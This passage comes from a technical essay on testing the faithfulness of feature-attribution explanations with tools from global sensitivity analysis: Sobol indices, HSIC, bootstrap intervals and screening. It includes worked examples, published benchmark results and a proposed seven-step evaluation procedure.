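| Weighted averages of nearby cases | 6.6 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.3 | 2.2 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| Kernel SHAP | not computed | not computed | 18.5 | 16.8 |

Cohort Shapley ranks first on the cohort test and last on the replacement test, while integrated gradients goes from last to second. Hama and colleagues ran the replacement test because, they say, the cohort scores can be considered unfair to methods like integrated gradients. Those methods look for features whose replacement changes the output, but the cohort test scores them on how much the features they pick move a cohort's average. The sizes of the scores aren't comparable between the two tests, because the replacement test used pairs chosen to have very different predictions.

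The gradient version in the table makes the idea practical for many features. It gradually lowers the weight of dissimilar cases instead of dropping them all at once, and credits each feature with its part of the change in the weighted average. Hama and colleagues applied it to 2,000 molecules described by 1,024 yes-or-no features. It took about half a second per molecule and scored 0.318 on cohort insertion. Estimating cohort Shapley from half a million random samples took about 75 seconds and scored 0.149.

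With so many features, though, most cohorts contain only the target. Hama and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that a cohort contains anything else. Suppose there are 2,000 other molecules and each differs from the target on at least 102 features. If the tester picks a set of features by tossing a coin for each, the chance that any other molecule matches the target on the whole set is at most 2,000/2¹⁰², less than one in 10²⁷. The cohort average then equals the target's prediction for almost every such mask, so a metric such as infidelity, computed on these masks, would be based on almost no variation. When features are added in order, only the first few can change the curve.

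### What the repaired tests answer

The program in the earlier example returns the first of two identical features, which are 0 or 1 with even odds, and ignores the second. Suppose the correct label is also their shared value. Ordinary (marginal) replacement gave drops of 0.5 for feature 1, 0 for feature 2 and 0.5 for both together.

If each repair works as intended, the drops change to 0 for removing either feature alone and 0.5 for removing both, the same as with conditional replacement. A network retrained without feature 1 learns to use feature 2, so its accuracy stays at 100 percent and falls to 50 percent only when both features are removed. A copy fine-tuned on masked inputs can learn to predict from whichever feature is present. A perfect infilling model restores the missing value from the other feature, and a cohort that matches the target on one feature matches it on both.

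Those numbers correctly describe where the information is. They would help a lender decide whether it can stop collecting one of the two facts. But a declined applicant can't learn from them which fact the program used, because both features get the same result. Only ordinary replacement distinguishes the features, by running the program on (0, 1), an input that never occurs. That result is trustworthy for a program this simple because anyone can read the rule. For a neural network, the tester has to judge whether the response to such an input is evidence of how the network handles real ones.

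Madsen and colleagues propose training the model on masked inputs before release, which changes the model instead of the test. If the released model has learned to rely on feature 2 when feature 1 is missing, drops of 0, 0 and 0.5 accurately describe how it responds to missing features.

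## Checking the metric itself: known answers, sampling error and agreement

Before sensitivity analysts trust a new method with a flood or climate model, they usually test it on formulas whose sensitivity indices they can calculate exactly. They also check how much its results vary from sample to sample and with the analyst's settings. Researchers have run similar checks on faithfulness metrics, but often only after the metrics were in use.

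### Formulas with exact indices

One of the standard test formulas is the Ishigami function,

Y = sin X₁ + a sin² X₂ + b X₃⁴ sin X₁

where the three inputs are independent and uniform between −π and π. Analysts often set a = 7 and b = 0.1. The variance of each component follows from a few averages:

1. The average of X₃⁴ is π⁴/5, so the main effect of input 1 is (1 + bπ⁴/5) sin X₁. Its variance is (1 + bπ⁴/5)²/2 = 4.346.
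2. The main effect of input 2 is a sin² X₂ minus its mean, with a variance of a²/8 = 6.125.
3. The average of sin X₁ is zero, so the mean output is the same for every value of X₃. Input 3 has no main effect.
4. The rest is an interaction between inputs 1 and 3, b(X₃⁴ − π⁴/5) sin X₁, with a variance of 8b²π⁸/225 = 3.374.

The variances add up to 13.845. The table gives the indices, along with those for a = 2 and b = 1, the values that Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2019) used in *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index*.

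| Input | First-order, a = 7, b = 0.1 | Total, a = 7, b = 0.1 | First-order, a = 2, b = 1 | Total, a = 2, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.314 | 0.558 | 0.383 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.244 | 0 | 0.616 |

With the usual constants, a linear regression gives inputs 2 and 3 scores of zero, because the output is symmetric in both. A method that measures only main effects scores input 2 correctly but misses input 3. With the other constants, input 2 hardly matters, so the function can be used to test whether a method recognises an unimportant input.

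We can test a faithfulness metric in the same way on a masked model written as a formula, like the three-feature example. A trained network is harder to use for this, because nobody knows the right attribution for it.

### A network with designed behaviour

Some researchers train a network on artificial data in which they know which features determine the label, and assume that the network uses those features. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab* that this assumption can be wrong. One of their networks reached 100 percent accuracy using only the objects near the edge of the image, although they had designed the objects in the centre to matter as well. They therefore set their networks' weights by hand instead of training them.

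Their main network takes an image with patches of several colours on a plain background and picks the patch colour with the most pixels. One part of the network outputs 1 for a pixel only if its red, green and blue values all match a target colour, and later layers add up these outputs. Pixels of the chosen colour therefore count in favour of the answer, pixels of the other patch colours count against it, and the background doesn't count. One of these hand-built networks has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, comparable to a small trained image classifier.

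Zhang and colleagues also built a version that malfunctions on unfamiliar inputs, as a trained network might. Any colour that is neither a target nor the background switches on extra units with random connections to the counting layers. For both versions, they ranked attribution methods by how well their maps matched the truth. The table gives the rank correlations between this ranking and those from three faithfulness metrics.

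| Response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The random response to unfamiliar colours lowered all three correlations, and the one for insertion fell to almost zero. The size of the drops depends on how strong Zhang and colleagues made that response, so the figures don't apply to trained networks.

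The bottom row is harder to interpret. Part of the remaining disagreement may arise because the score for matching the truth depends on the sizes of the attributions, whereas insertion and deletion curves depend only on their order. The correlations are also imprecise because they come from a small number of attribution methods.

The hand-built network also helped test the attribution methods themselves. Integrated gradients failed Zhang and colleagues' test with black as the reference value but passed with the true background colour, a nearly black grey. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong.

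### Reference answers from physics

Another way to get known answers is to train a network to imitate a system whose equations are known. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified convection model with three variables. The network predicted these variables a short time ahead and explained 99.99 percent of the variance on held-out data.

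They then derived three reference answers from the equations, without using the network:

- the derivative of each predicted variable with respect to each starting variable, for comparison with plain gradients
- that derivative multiplied by the starting value, for comparison with gradient-times-input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)
- the derivative averaged along a path from the system's mean state and multiplied by the distance from that state, for comparison with integrated gradients and Shapley values

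Higgs and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with these references at 500 points, using four measures of agreement. Some measures distinguished matching from mismatched references much better than others. Attributions had the same sign as the reference in 90 to 100 percent of cases when the reference matched the method, and in 65 to 76 percent when it didn't. The correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the reference values showed a clearer difference, ranging from 0.86 to 0.99 for matching references and from 0.19 to 0.33 for mismatched ones. These ranges exclude one variant of LRP that keeps only positive contributions and agreed poorly with its own reference.

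Comparing an attribution with a mismatched reference is as misleading as marking a first-order index wrong because it differs from the exact total index. But these references describe the physics, while an attribution is supposed to describe the network. The explanations disagreed most with the physics in the stable parts of the system, where the network's forecasts were most accurate. Small errors don't grow there, so a network can predict well even if its derivatives are wrong, and a faithful explanation of that network would then disagree with the reference. Higgs and colleagues say their comparison isn't a substitute for faithfulness metrics.

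### Sampling error and dummy inputs

Sensitivity analysts usually estimate indices from a limited number of runs, so they check how much the estimates would change with a different sample. The simplest check is to increase the sample size until the indices, or at least their order, stop changing. Another is the bootstrap, which needs no new model runs. The analyst draws rows from the existing sample at random, with replacement, until there are as many as before, and recalculates the index. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. In the two-matrix design, each draw has to keep a row of A together with the matching rows of B and the hybrid matrices.

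Analysts can also add a dummy input that the model doesn't use. Its true index is zero, so any nonzero estimate for it is error, and a real input that scores no higher than the dummy may have no effect either.

Both checks are easy to apply to faithfulness metrics. Suppose a tester measures a faithfulness correlation of 0.6 from 100 random masks. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71, so another explanation that scores 0.65 on a separate set of masks isn't clearly better. Averaging over a thousand inputs, as Ancona and colleagues did, makes comparisons between methods much more precise, but it doesn't help the declined applicant, who has only one explanation. To compare two explanations of the same decision, the tester can use the same masks for both and bootstrap the difference between their scores.

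The three measures of overdue debt in the credit example are already dummies, because replacing them with the reference values can't change the output. If a tester estimates each feature's effect from random masks, the estimates for these three should be zero, and their distance from zero shows the size of the error. With conditional replacement they would no longer be dummies, because the overdue debt could carry information about other features.

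Benchmarks that compare many attribution methods can also show differences that are due to chance. Ten methods form 45 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5 percent significance level would produce about two significant differences even if all ten methods were equally good.

### A faithfulness result with its uncertainty

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, corrected for such chance findings. They studied features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, most of them zero for any one text. Researchers hope that each number will correspond to something a person can name. The language model was GPT-2 Small, and the autoencoder had 32,768 features. The test had four steps:

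1. Train a classifier to predict from the features whether a sentence from a film review is positive.
2. Compute each feature's SHAP value for that classifier, averaged over 2,000 sentences.
3. Increase one feature at a time inside GPT-2, and record the change in how strongly it favours "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.
4. Correlate the sizes of the SHAP values with the sizes of these changes across the 116 features that were active often enough and that the classifier used.

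The rank correlation was 0.256 for a linear classifier and 0.279 for a small neural network. Xie and Al-Moubayed adjusted the p-values to limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The adjusted p-values were 0.011 and 0.009, so both correlations were significant at the 5 percent level. With 116 features, the confidence interval around 0.256 is roughly 0.08 to 0.42, so the relation is probably real but could be very weak. SHAP did not predict the direction of the changes, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither of which was significant. When they repeated the test on samples of only 20 features with ten random seeds, no correlation was significant after the correction.

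They also ran a test with known answers, which helps to tell a poor attribution from an insensitive experiment. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored 0.79 at picking out the features that had changed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, it scored 0.52. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77 percent of the deletions, so a failure to register the edits doesn't explain the low score.

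The correlations are little evidence of whether SHAP is faithful to the classifiers. The SHAP values for the linear classifier are exact. The interventions changed GPT-2, which may use the features differently from a classifier trained on top of it. A correlation of 0.256 therefore shows that the classifier is a poor guide to what drives GPT-2, and attributing the same classifier more accurately would not fix that.

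### The analyst's choices as uncertain inputs

Every sensitivity analysis involves choices, and analysts can study their effects with a second sensitivity analysis. Puy and colleagues did this for PAWN, an index that measures how much the output's distribution shifts when the analyst confines one input to a narrow interval. The analyst chooses the number of runs, the number of intervals, a random subsample for the comparison, and whether to summarise the shifts by their mean, median or maximum. Puy and colleagues treated these four choices as uncertain inputs and recalculated PAWN for thousands of combinations.

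One of their test functions has 20 inputs, of which six matter only through interactions and ten have no influence. The range of PAWN values for the six overlapped with the range for the ten by 75 to 95 percent. For the total index, which also involves choices, the overlap was at most 4 percent. Choosing good settings in advance reduced PAWN's overlap only to between 35 and 90 percent.

In their 2020 comparison of eight estimators of the total index, Puy and colleagues also randomised the test functions. For each trial, they picked the shape of each input's effect at random from a list of ten, including a straight line, a jump, a wave and no effect. They then added products of two or three of these with random weights. The median correlation between the estimated and true rankings was about 0.9 for the four best estimators, about 0.35 for three others and 0.2 for the last. They calculated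 the "true" indices from a much larger sample using Jansen's estimator, one of the eight, so the comparison isn't perfectly neutral.

The choice of how to score the rankings accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the variance in the estimators' results. The separate effects of all the choices added up to only about 45 to 70 percent, so interactions between choices caused much of the variation. Puy and colleagues therefore advise against benchmarks that change one setting at a time.

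Faithfulness benchmarks can have interactions that are just as strong. In Blücher and colleagues' comparison, changing either the order of removal or the replacement moved integrated gradients between first and last place, but changing both left its rank unchanged. Each choice has a first-order index of zero, because it has no effect on the rank averaged over the other choice, and a total index of 1, like the features of the exclusive-or model.

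### Reliability across images

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, took their checks from psychological testing, where researchers have to show that a test gives consistent results. They asked whether a metric ranks attribution methods in the same order on every image, whether images that score well for one method also score well for others, and whether different metrics agree about the same explanations. They measured the first with Krippendorff's alpha,

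α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random.

They applied these checks to four attribution methods and a simple edge detector, using one classifier of small photographs. The metrics were the area over the perturbation curve and a correlation based on replacing single pixels. They concluded that the metrics could be unreliable for individual images, depended on details such as the replacement colour, and did not measure the same quality.

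Consistency across images isn't always a good sign. The drop in a class probability can't exceed its starting value, so every method can score higher on images the classifier was sure about. Scores for different methods would then rise and fall together even if the metric measured nothing useful about the explanations. A ranking that varies between images may also be right, if one method works better on some of them.

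Tomsett and colleagues left out a fourth standard check, repeating the same test, because their attribution methods and classifier always give the same results. But they calculated the single-pixel metric from 100 of the 1,024 pixels, chosen at random, and one of their replacement values for pixels was a random colour. Another draw would have given different scores, so repeating the test would have been worthwhile.

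*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later applied the same consistency tests to metrics for image explanations, and stresses that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be valid. Shanklin and colleagues cite a comparison of how often metrics score a faithful explanation better than a random one, which tests validity, and a study that found some faithfulness metrics too unreliable for real use.

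### Three metrics with three winners

Metrics can disagree even when every score is exact. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model that has four features and an output of 20 when all are present. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The output is 1 with only features 1 and 2 present, 7 with only 2 and 3, 6 with only 3 and 4, and 5 with only 1 and 4. They compare three attributions and select the two highest-scoring features from each.

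| Attribution | Named features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one metric, and any two metrics rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. The model is fairly ordinary, in that adding a feature never lowers its output. The version of infidelity in the proof removes one feature at a time, so the leave-one-out scores in the first row necessarily do best on it.

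The conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness comes from interactions. Adding the two scores and subtracting the full output gives the joint effect, which is the part of the output that requires both the named features and the others. It is 14 + 19 − 20 = 13 in the first and third rows, and 8 in the second. When two explanations have the same joint effect, the one with higher comprehensiveness also has the lower sufficiency score, so the metrics agree. In an additive model the joint effect is always zero, so these two metrics can't conflict. Infidelity can still conflict with them, because it also depends on the sizes of the attribution scores.

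### Different questions or measurement error

Shanklin and colleagues explain such conflicts by dividing a metric into three parts: which comparisons it makes, how it assesses the model's responses, and how it combines those assessments into a score. Infidelity changes the input at random, takes the squared gap between the predicted and actual drops in the model's output, and averages the results. Comprehensiveness makes only one comparison and uses the drop itself as the assessment.

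Some researchers argue that faithfulness means accuracy about the model, but an attribution doesn't come with a precise claim to check. It could be read as a prediction of what happens when each feature changes, or only as a list of the features that matter most. Someone has to choose a reading and justify it by the form and purpose of the explanation and the rules that apply to it.

A credit notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference applicant close to the approval threshold. Nair and colleagues' method allows this, but the reference applicant in their example had a predicted chance of default far below the cut-off.

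How to treat interactions is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone, while missed payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives short history and high use 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either short history or high use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. Leave-one-out would list short history and high use, but it would give both zero if either one alone were enough to add the full 4.

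The alternative view is that the metrics are imperfect measurements of one quality, so disagreement between them is error. Tomsett and colleagues start from this view when they check whether metrics agree. Both situations occur in sensitivity analysis. Input 3 of the Ishigami function has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.244, and both values are correct because the indices measure different quantities. When two estimators of the total index disagree, at least one of them is wrong. More runs usually bring sound estimators of the same index closer together, but they can't remove the difference between the first-order and total indices.

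In the four-feature proof, measurement error can't explain the disagreement because all the scores are exact. Comparisons on trained networks probably involve both measurement error and genuine disagreement. AttributionLab's rank correlations improved when the network stopped reacting to unfamiliar colours, which suggests that error caused part of the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues also accept that some choices, such as the reference value, could count as a source of either.

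Sarpong and Commey recommend using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible when the explanation's use is unknown, but averaging the scores would combine measurements of different things. When the use is known, the tester should choose and justify the metric before seeing any results. Otherwise a developer could calculate all three scores in the table, report the most favourable one, and find a purpose that fits it.

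## A faithfulness test built on sensitivity-analysis practice

The first part of the test proposed here is to choose a metric and justify it before seeing any results. The test's parts come from published work in both fields, but their combination is new and has no track record on trained networks.

### The seven steps

1. State the claim. An attribution can claim to rank features, to show which ones someone can ignore, or to predict how much the output changes when someone replaces features. The tester writes down which claim the explanation makes and sets a pass mark.
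2. Declare the replacement: the reference values or the distribution they come from, and the output scale. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that asks attribution studies to report such choices, and a test of an attribution involves the same ones.
3. Draw the masks without looking at the attribution. The tester keeps each feature with a stated probability and uses the same masks for every attribution. In the framework of Shanklin and colleagues, testers can't use the model's outputs to select comparisons, but they can use the explanation, as comprehensiveness does. This step rules that out too.
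4. Score each claim with its own statistic. For a ranking, this is the rank correlation between the sizes of the attribution scores and the first-order indices. For ignorable features, it is the total index of the whole list. For predicted changes, it is the explained variance on held-out masks, meaning masks that played no part in fitting the attribution.
5. Report the additive share beside the explained variance, so that nobody blames the attribution for the model's interactions.
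6. Give a bootstrap interval for each score and include a dummy feature.
7. Repeat the test with other reference values, patch sizes, output scales and keep probabilities, and report how much of the variation in the score each choice causes.

The total index suits lists of ignorable features because it measures the smallest error possible without those features. *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) proves that the total index of a group of inputs equals the squared error of the best approximation that doesn't use the group, divided by the output's variance. With a total index of 0.05, even the best such approximation misses 5 percent of the variance. Fixing the inputs at particular values is a cruder approximation. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for stochastic chemical kinetics* (2013) shows that if the analyst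 draws those values at random, the average error is twice the total index.

For predicted changes, the explained variance is

R² = 1 − Σ [v(z) − c − Σ φᵢzᵢ]² / Σ [v(z) − v̄]²

where the outer sums run over the held-out masks and v̄ is the mean output. The constant c cancels when the tester compares two masks, so a claim about changes doesn't specify it, and the tester can fit it on separate masks.

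The dummy is an extra switch that isn't connected to anything. Flipping it leaves the input unchanged, so its total index, when computed from flips, is exactly zero unless the model is random or the code has a bug. The dummy is more useful for regression coefficients, which come from comparing different masks and so contain sampling error. Adding a dummy column to the regression requires no extra model runs.

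### A run on three features

The tester compares two attributions for the three-feature model, the Shapley values (2.25, 1.25, 1) and the leave-one-out drops (1.5, 0.5, 1). The tester keeps each feature half the time and can run all eight masks, so there is no sampling error. For the second claim, the tester treats each attribution's lowest-scoring feature as ignorable. The last two rows give the areas computed with Hama and colleagues' formulas.

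| Claim or test | Statistic | Shapley values | Leave-one-out drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Rank correlation with first-order indices | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ignorable feature | Total index (lower is better) | 0.122 (feature 3) | 0.260 (feature 2) |
| Predicted changes | Explained variance | 0.931 | 0.794 |
| Predicted changes | Explained variance divided by additive share | 1 | 0.85 |
| Deletion | Sum of outputs (lower is better) | 8.5 | 9.5 |
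| Insertion | Sum of outputs (higher is better) | 11 | 11.5 |

The Shapley values do better on all three claims and on deletion, but worse on insertion. If the pass mark for ignorable features were a total index of 0.05, both attributions would fail, because every feature in this model matters. Comparing their deletion curves can't show that both fail, only that one is better or that they tie.

Explained variance also depends on the sizes of the scores. The list (100, 2, 1) has the same deletion and insertion curves as the Shapley values, but its explained variance is −1,166.

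### Repeating the test under other choices

The result for predicted changes depends on how often the tester keeps each feature.

| Probability of keeping a feature | Shapley values | Leave-one-out drops | Additive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.931 | 0.794 | 0.931 |
| 0.9 | 0.788 | 0.943 | 0.953 |

The two attributions tie at a probability of 0.75. At 0.9, about 97 percent of the masks remove at most one feature, which is the case that leave-one-out measures. Someone who wants to know the effect of correcting one entry in a file should choose a high probability, and the leave-one-out drops should then score better. The claim in step 1 therefore has to include roughly how many features change at once.

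Step 7 treats these choices as uncertain inputs. In the four scores above, the choice of attribution and the keep probability each account for less than half a percent of the variance alone, while their interaction accounts for 99.6 percent. A tester who averaged over the two probabilities would find the attributions almost equal, although each does clearly better than the other at one of them.

The same calculation works on published scores. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) explains the decisions of a small language model on 100 inputs. When the tester deleted the words named in the explanation, comprehensiveness was 0.664 for S1-SHAP, a variant of SHAP, and 0.658 for KernelSHAP. When the tester replaced the words with a mask marker, the scores were 0.598 and 0.584. The choice between deletion and masking accounts for 98 percent of the variance in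 these four scores, and the attribution method for 2 percent. But S1-SHAP scored higher both times, so that choice changed the scores without changing the ranking. The tester should therefore decompose the difference between two attributions as well as the scores themselves.

The output scale can change the additive share. Suppose two features each add 2 to the log-odds, starting from zero. The additive share is 100 percent in log-odds. The probability is 0.5 with neither feature, 0.881 with either one alone and 0.982 with both. On this scale the additive share is 86 percent, because the second feature adds less when the first has already raised the probability.

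Wickstrøm and colleagues count at least three settings in any faithfulness metric. Repeating the test for every combination of three settings with three reasonable values each takes 27 runs, so it may be practical to test only a random sample of the combinations.

### The cost for 196 patches

A 224 × 224 pixel image divides into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. In *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022), explaining a ResNet50 prediction from 1,536 masked images took about 1.7 seconds, or roughly 1.1 milliseconds per model run. The times in the table assume the same speed.

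| Calculation | Model runs | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve | 197 | 0.2 seconds |
| Explained variance on random masks | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 11 seconds |
| All first-order and total indices, N = 512 | 512 × (196 + 2) = 101,376 | 110 seconds |

For a thousand images, computing the indices would take about 30 hours, and running 10,000 masks per image would take about three hours. Larger models would take much longer.

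The number of masks needed to estimate the explained variance depends on the precision required. A correlation of 0.6 has a 95 percent interval of about 0.56 to 0.64 with 1,000 masks, and 0.59 to 0.61 with 10,000, the number Kang and colleagues used.

Estimating the additive share takes more masks than estimating the score, because the tester has to fit 196 coefficients. If the true share is 60 percent, a regression fitted on 1,000 masks will explain about 68 percent of the variance on those masks and about 50 percent on new ones. With 10,000 masks, it will explain about 61 and 59 percent. The true share usually lies between the two figures, so reporting both shows how well the tester has estimated it.

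Flipping switches instead of copying values from a second matrix roughly halves the number of runs needed for the total indices, to 256 × 197 = 50,432, with the same number of informative comparisons. The ranking of the patches also stabilizes in fewer runs than the index values do. In an image test with 49 regions, Fel and colleagues found that total indices from 1,000 runs had a rank correlation of 0.8 with those from 10,000 runs, and that using 7,000 runs raised the correlation to 0.97.

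### Grouping and screening first

Most patches in a photograph may have little effect on the classifier, and the tester can find these by testing patches in groups. A group's total index includes every component that involves any of its members, so it is at least as large as each member's total index. If a group's index is close to zero, the tester can drop the whole group. Hart and Gremaud also note that, when the inputs are independent, a group's total index is at most the sum of its members' total indices. Independent masks satisfy this condition even if the pixels are correlated.

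The tester should toss a separate coin for each patch in a group to decide whether to replace it, rather than replacing the whole group at once. If one patch raises the output by 1 and its neighbour lowers it by 1, replacing both leaves the output unchanged, and the group would wrongly seem unimportant.

Iooss and Lemaître recommend screening before computing indices. For 196 patches, the sequence could be:

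1. Divide the patches into 14 groups of 14 and run ten Morris trajectories over the groups, which takes 10 × 15 = 150 runs. Suppose that four groups affect the output.
2. Run ten trajectories over the 56 patches in those groups, which takes 570 runs. Suppose that 20 patches matter.
3. Compute the indices of those 20 with N = 512, keeping the other 176 patches at their actual values. This takes 512 × 22 = 11,264 runs.
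4. Repeat 512 of the masks with the 176 dropped patches set at random. The mean squared change in the output, divided by the variance, measures the error from fixing them.

The total is 12,496 runs, about an eighth as many as the full analysis needs. This reduction depends on the assumed numbers of important groups and patches, and would disappear if the classifier used the whole image. The last step matters because ten trajectories can easily miss a patch that has an effect only in a rare combination, although 512 runs can also miss one if the combination is rare enough.

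When the tester can fade patches gradually and has access to the model's gradients, derivative-based measures can screen the patches with less computation. However, Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, warn that these measures can rank the influential inputs in a similar order to total indices only if the model is linear or nearly linear. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) extends a related measure to groups of inputs and finds that it works well for them on a test function with nine inputs.

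Even with an eighth of the computation, a tester who has computed all the indices for one image hardly needs the attribution any more. The full test makes most sense on a sample of inputs, to check a faster attribution method that the developer will use for the rest.

### Skewed and bounded outputs

Variance gives the most weight to masks whose output is far from the mean. A feature that raises a probability from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies the odds by about ten, but it adds almost nothing to the variance compared with a feature that raises a probability from 0.4 to 0.6. Measuring the output in log-odds corrects this, though it can give too much weight to unimportant differences between tiny probabilities.

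*Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures* (2013) describes variance as a restricted summary of the output's distribution that is inadequate for many case studies. One of its alternatives is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how far an input and the output are from being statistically independent. For a patch that the tester keeps half the time, with the simplest comparison of switch settings (same or different), the definition reduces to

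HSIC = ⅛ × { E[l(y₁, y₁′)] + E[l(y₀, y₀′)] − 2E[l(y₁, y₀)] }

Here y₁ and y₁′ are outputs for two random masks that keep the patch, and y₀ and y₀′ are outputs for two that replace it. The function l scores how similar two outputs are. If keeping the patch doesn't affect the distribution of the output, all three averages are equal and HSIC is zero.

If l is the product of the two outputs, HSIC equals half the main-effect variance. Novello and colleagues instead use a bell-shaped function, which is 1 for equal outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this function, HSIC also responds to a patch that changes the spread of the output but not its mean. In the three-feature model, with the width of the bell set to the median output of 3, features 2 and 3 have HSIC scores of 0.30 and 0.16 relative to feature 1, close to their relative main-effect variances of 0.31 and 0.20.

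Novello and colleagues turned HSIC into an attribution method and compared it with others on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the results for ResNet50.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, 1,536 runs | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.7 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.4 |
| Total index | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.124 | 0.497 | 0.1 |

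The HSIC paper suggests that deletion favours HSIC's sharper heatmaps and insertion favours RISE's more diffuse ones. But in its object detection test, HSIC had the best insertion score of three methods and the worst deletion score, so sharpness may not fully explain how the methods rank. The paper also computes a faithfulness correlation and puts its estimation variance at about 20 percent, which supports reporting such scores with intervals.

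HSIC is faster than the total index because one set of masks serves every patch, whereas the total index needs separate runs for each. A regression on random masks has the same advantage. Both methods save runs by looking at one patch at a time and averaging over the others, which can hide interactions. In the exclusive-or model, the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability whether or not the tester keeps feature 1. HSIC is therefore zero for both features, although their total indices are 1. A low HSIC score for a single patch therefore can't show that the patch is safe to ignore.

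HSIC also has a total version, which *Hybrid Uncertainty Sensitivity Analysis Based on the HSIC for High-Dimensional Responses* (2026) defines for each input as 1 minus the ratio of the HSIC of all the other inputs together to the HSIC of all the inputs. This definition requires special similarity functions for the inputs. With other functions, adding an input to a group can lower the group's score, as *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* (2026) points out. Novello and colleagues derive a suitable function for masks that keep or hide each patch with equal probability, and use it to find pairs of patches that interact. In a photograph of a puma, the pair covering its left and right whiskers scored 9.2, compared with 8.2 for the most important single patch. They picked such photographs because the interactions were clear, and say that not every image has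 significant ones.

*New improvements in the use of dependence measures for sensitivity analysis* (2014) suggests screening with dependence measures such as HSIC, which need few runs, and then computing variance indices for the remaining inputs. For faithfulness tests, the exclusive-or example is a reason to screen with Morris trajectories instead. HSIC is more useful as a second check on the ranking when the output is skewed.

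### Methods fitted to random masks

Some attribution methods are themselves regressions on masked inputs. LIME and KernelSHAP fit linear models. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) fits decision trees to sampled masks and calculates interactions from the trees. A critic could say that such methods do best on a test of explained variance by construction.

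Holding out masks prevents a method from scoring well by memorising the outputs it was fitted to, but the method still benefits if the training and test masks come from the same distribution. That advantage is fair if the explanation is only meant to predict outputs for masks from that distribution. If it is meant to do more, the tester should add a keep probability that the method wasn't fitted to. In the three-feature model, the Shapley values are the best linear fit at a keep probability of 0.5, but they score worse than the leave-one-out drops at 0.9.

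Fitted methods also do well on some tests they weren't fitted to. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, LIME, KernelSHAP and S1-SHAP consistently beat leave-one-out on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion. On one task, their log-odds comprehensiveness was 4.7 to 4.9, versus 4.1 for leave-one-out. Kang and colleagues' SPEX was competitive at finding the features whose removal changes the output most, although it fits all masks equally. These tests still replace words, as the fitting does, so they are only partly independent of it.

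### A perfect ratio for a useless list

Dividing the explained variance by the additive share can make a bad explanation look good. For example, the product of ten switches, each on with probability one half, has an additive share of about 1 percent. The best list of scores therefore explains only about 1 percent of the variance, but its ratio is 1.

The tester should report the explained variance first and the ratio second, because the ratio shows only whether a better list of scores was possible. The tester can also set a minimum additive share in advance, much as sensitivity analysts distrust regression coefficients when R² is low. Below that minimum, the attribution fails however well it was computed, and the explanation should describe interactions instead. The minimum has to depend on the use. For example, a credit notice that lists two facts separately could mislead an applicant if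 the facts mattered only in combination, even with a ratio of 1.

### The missing sign

Total indices have no sign. Fel and colleagues tried to add one by covering each region alone, and they recommend this signed version for photographs with several objects, but its results were mixed even there. On one set of such photographs, the signed version raised the Pointing Game score from 87.7 to 89.8 percent for one classifier but lowered it from 89.6 to 86.7 percent for another.

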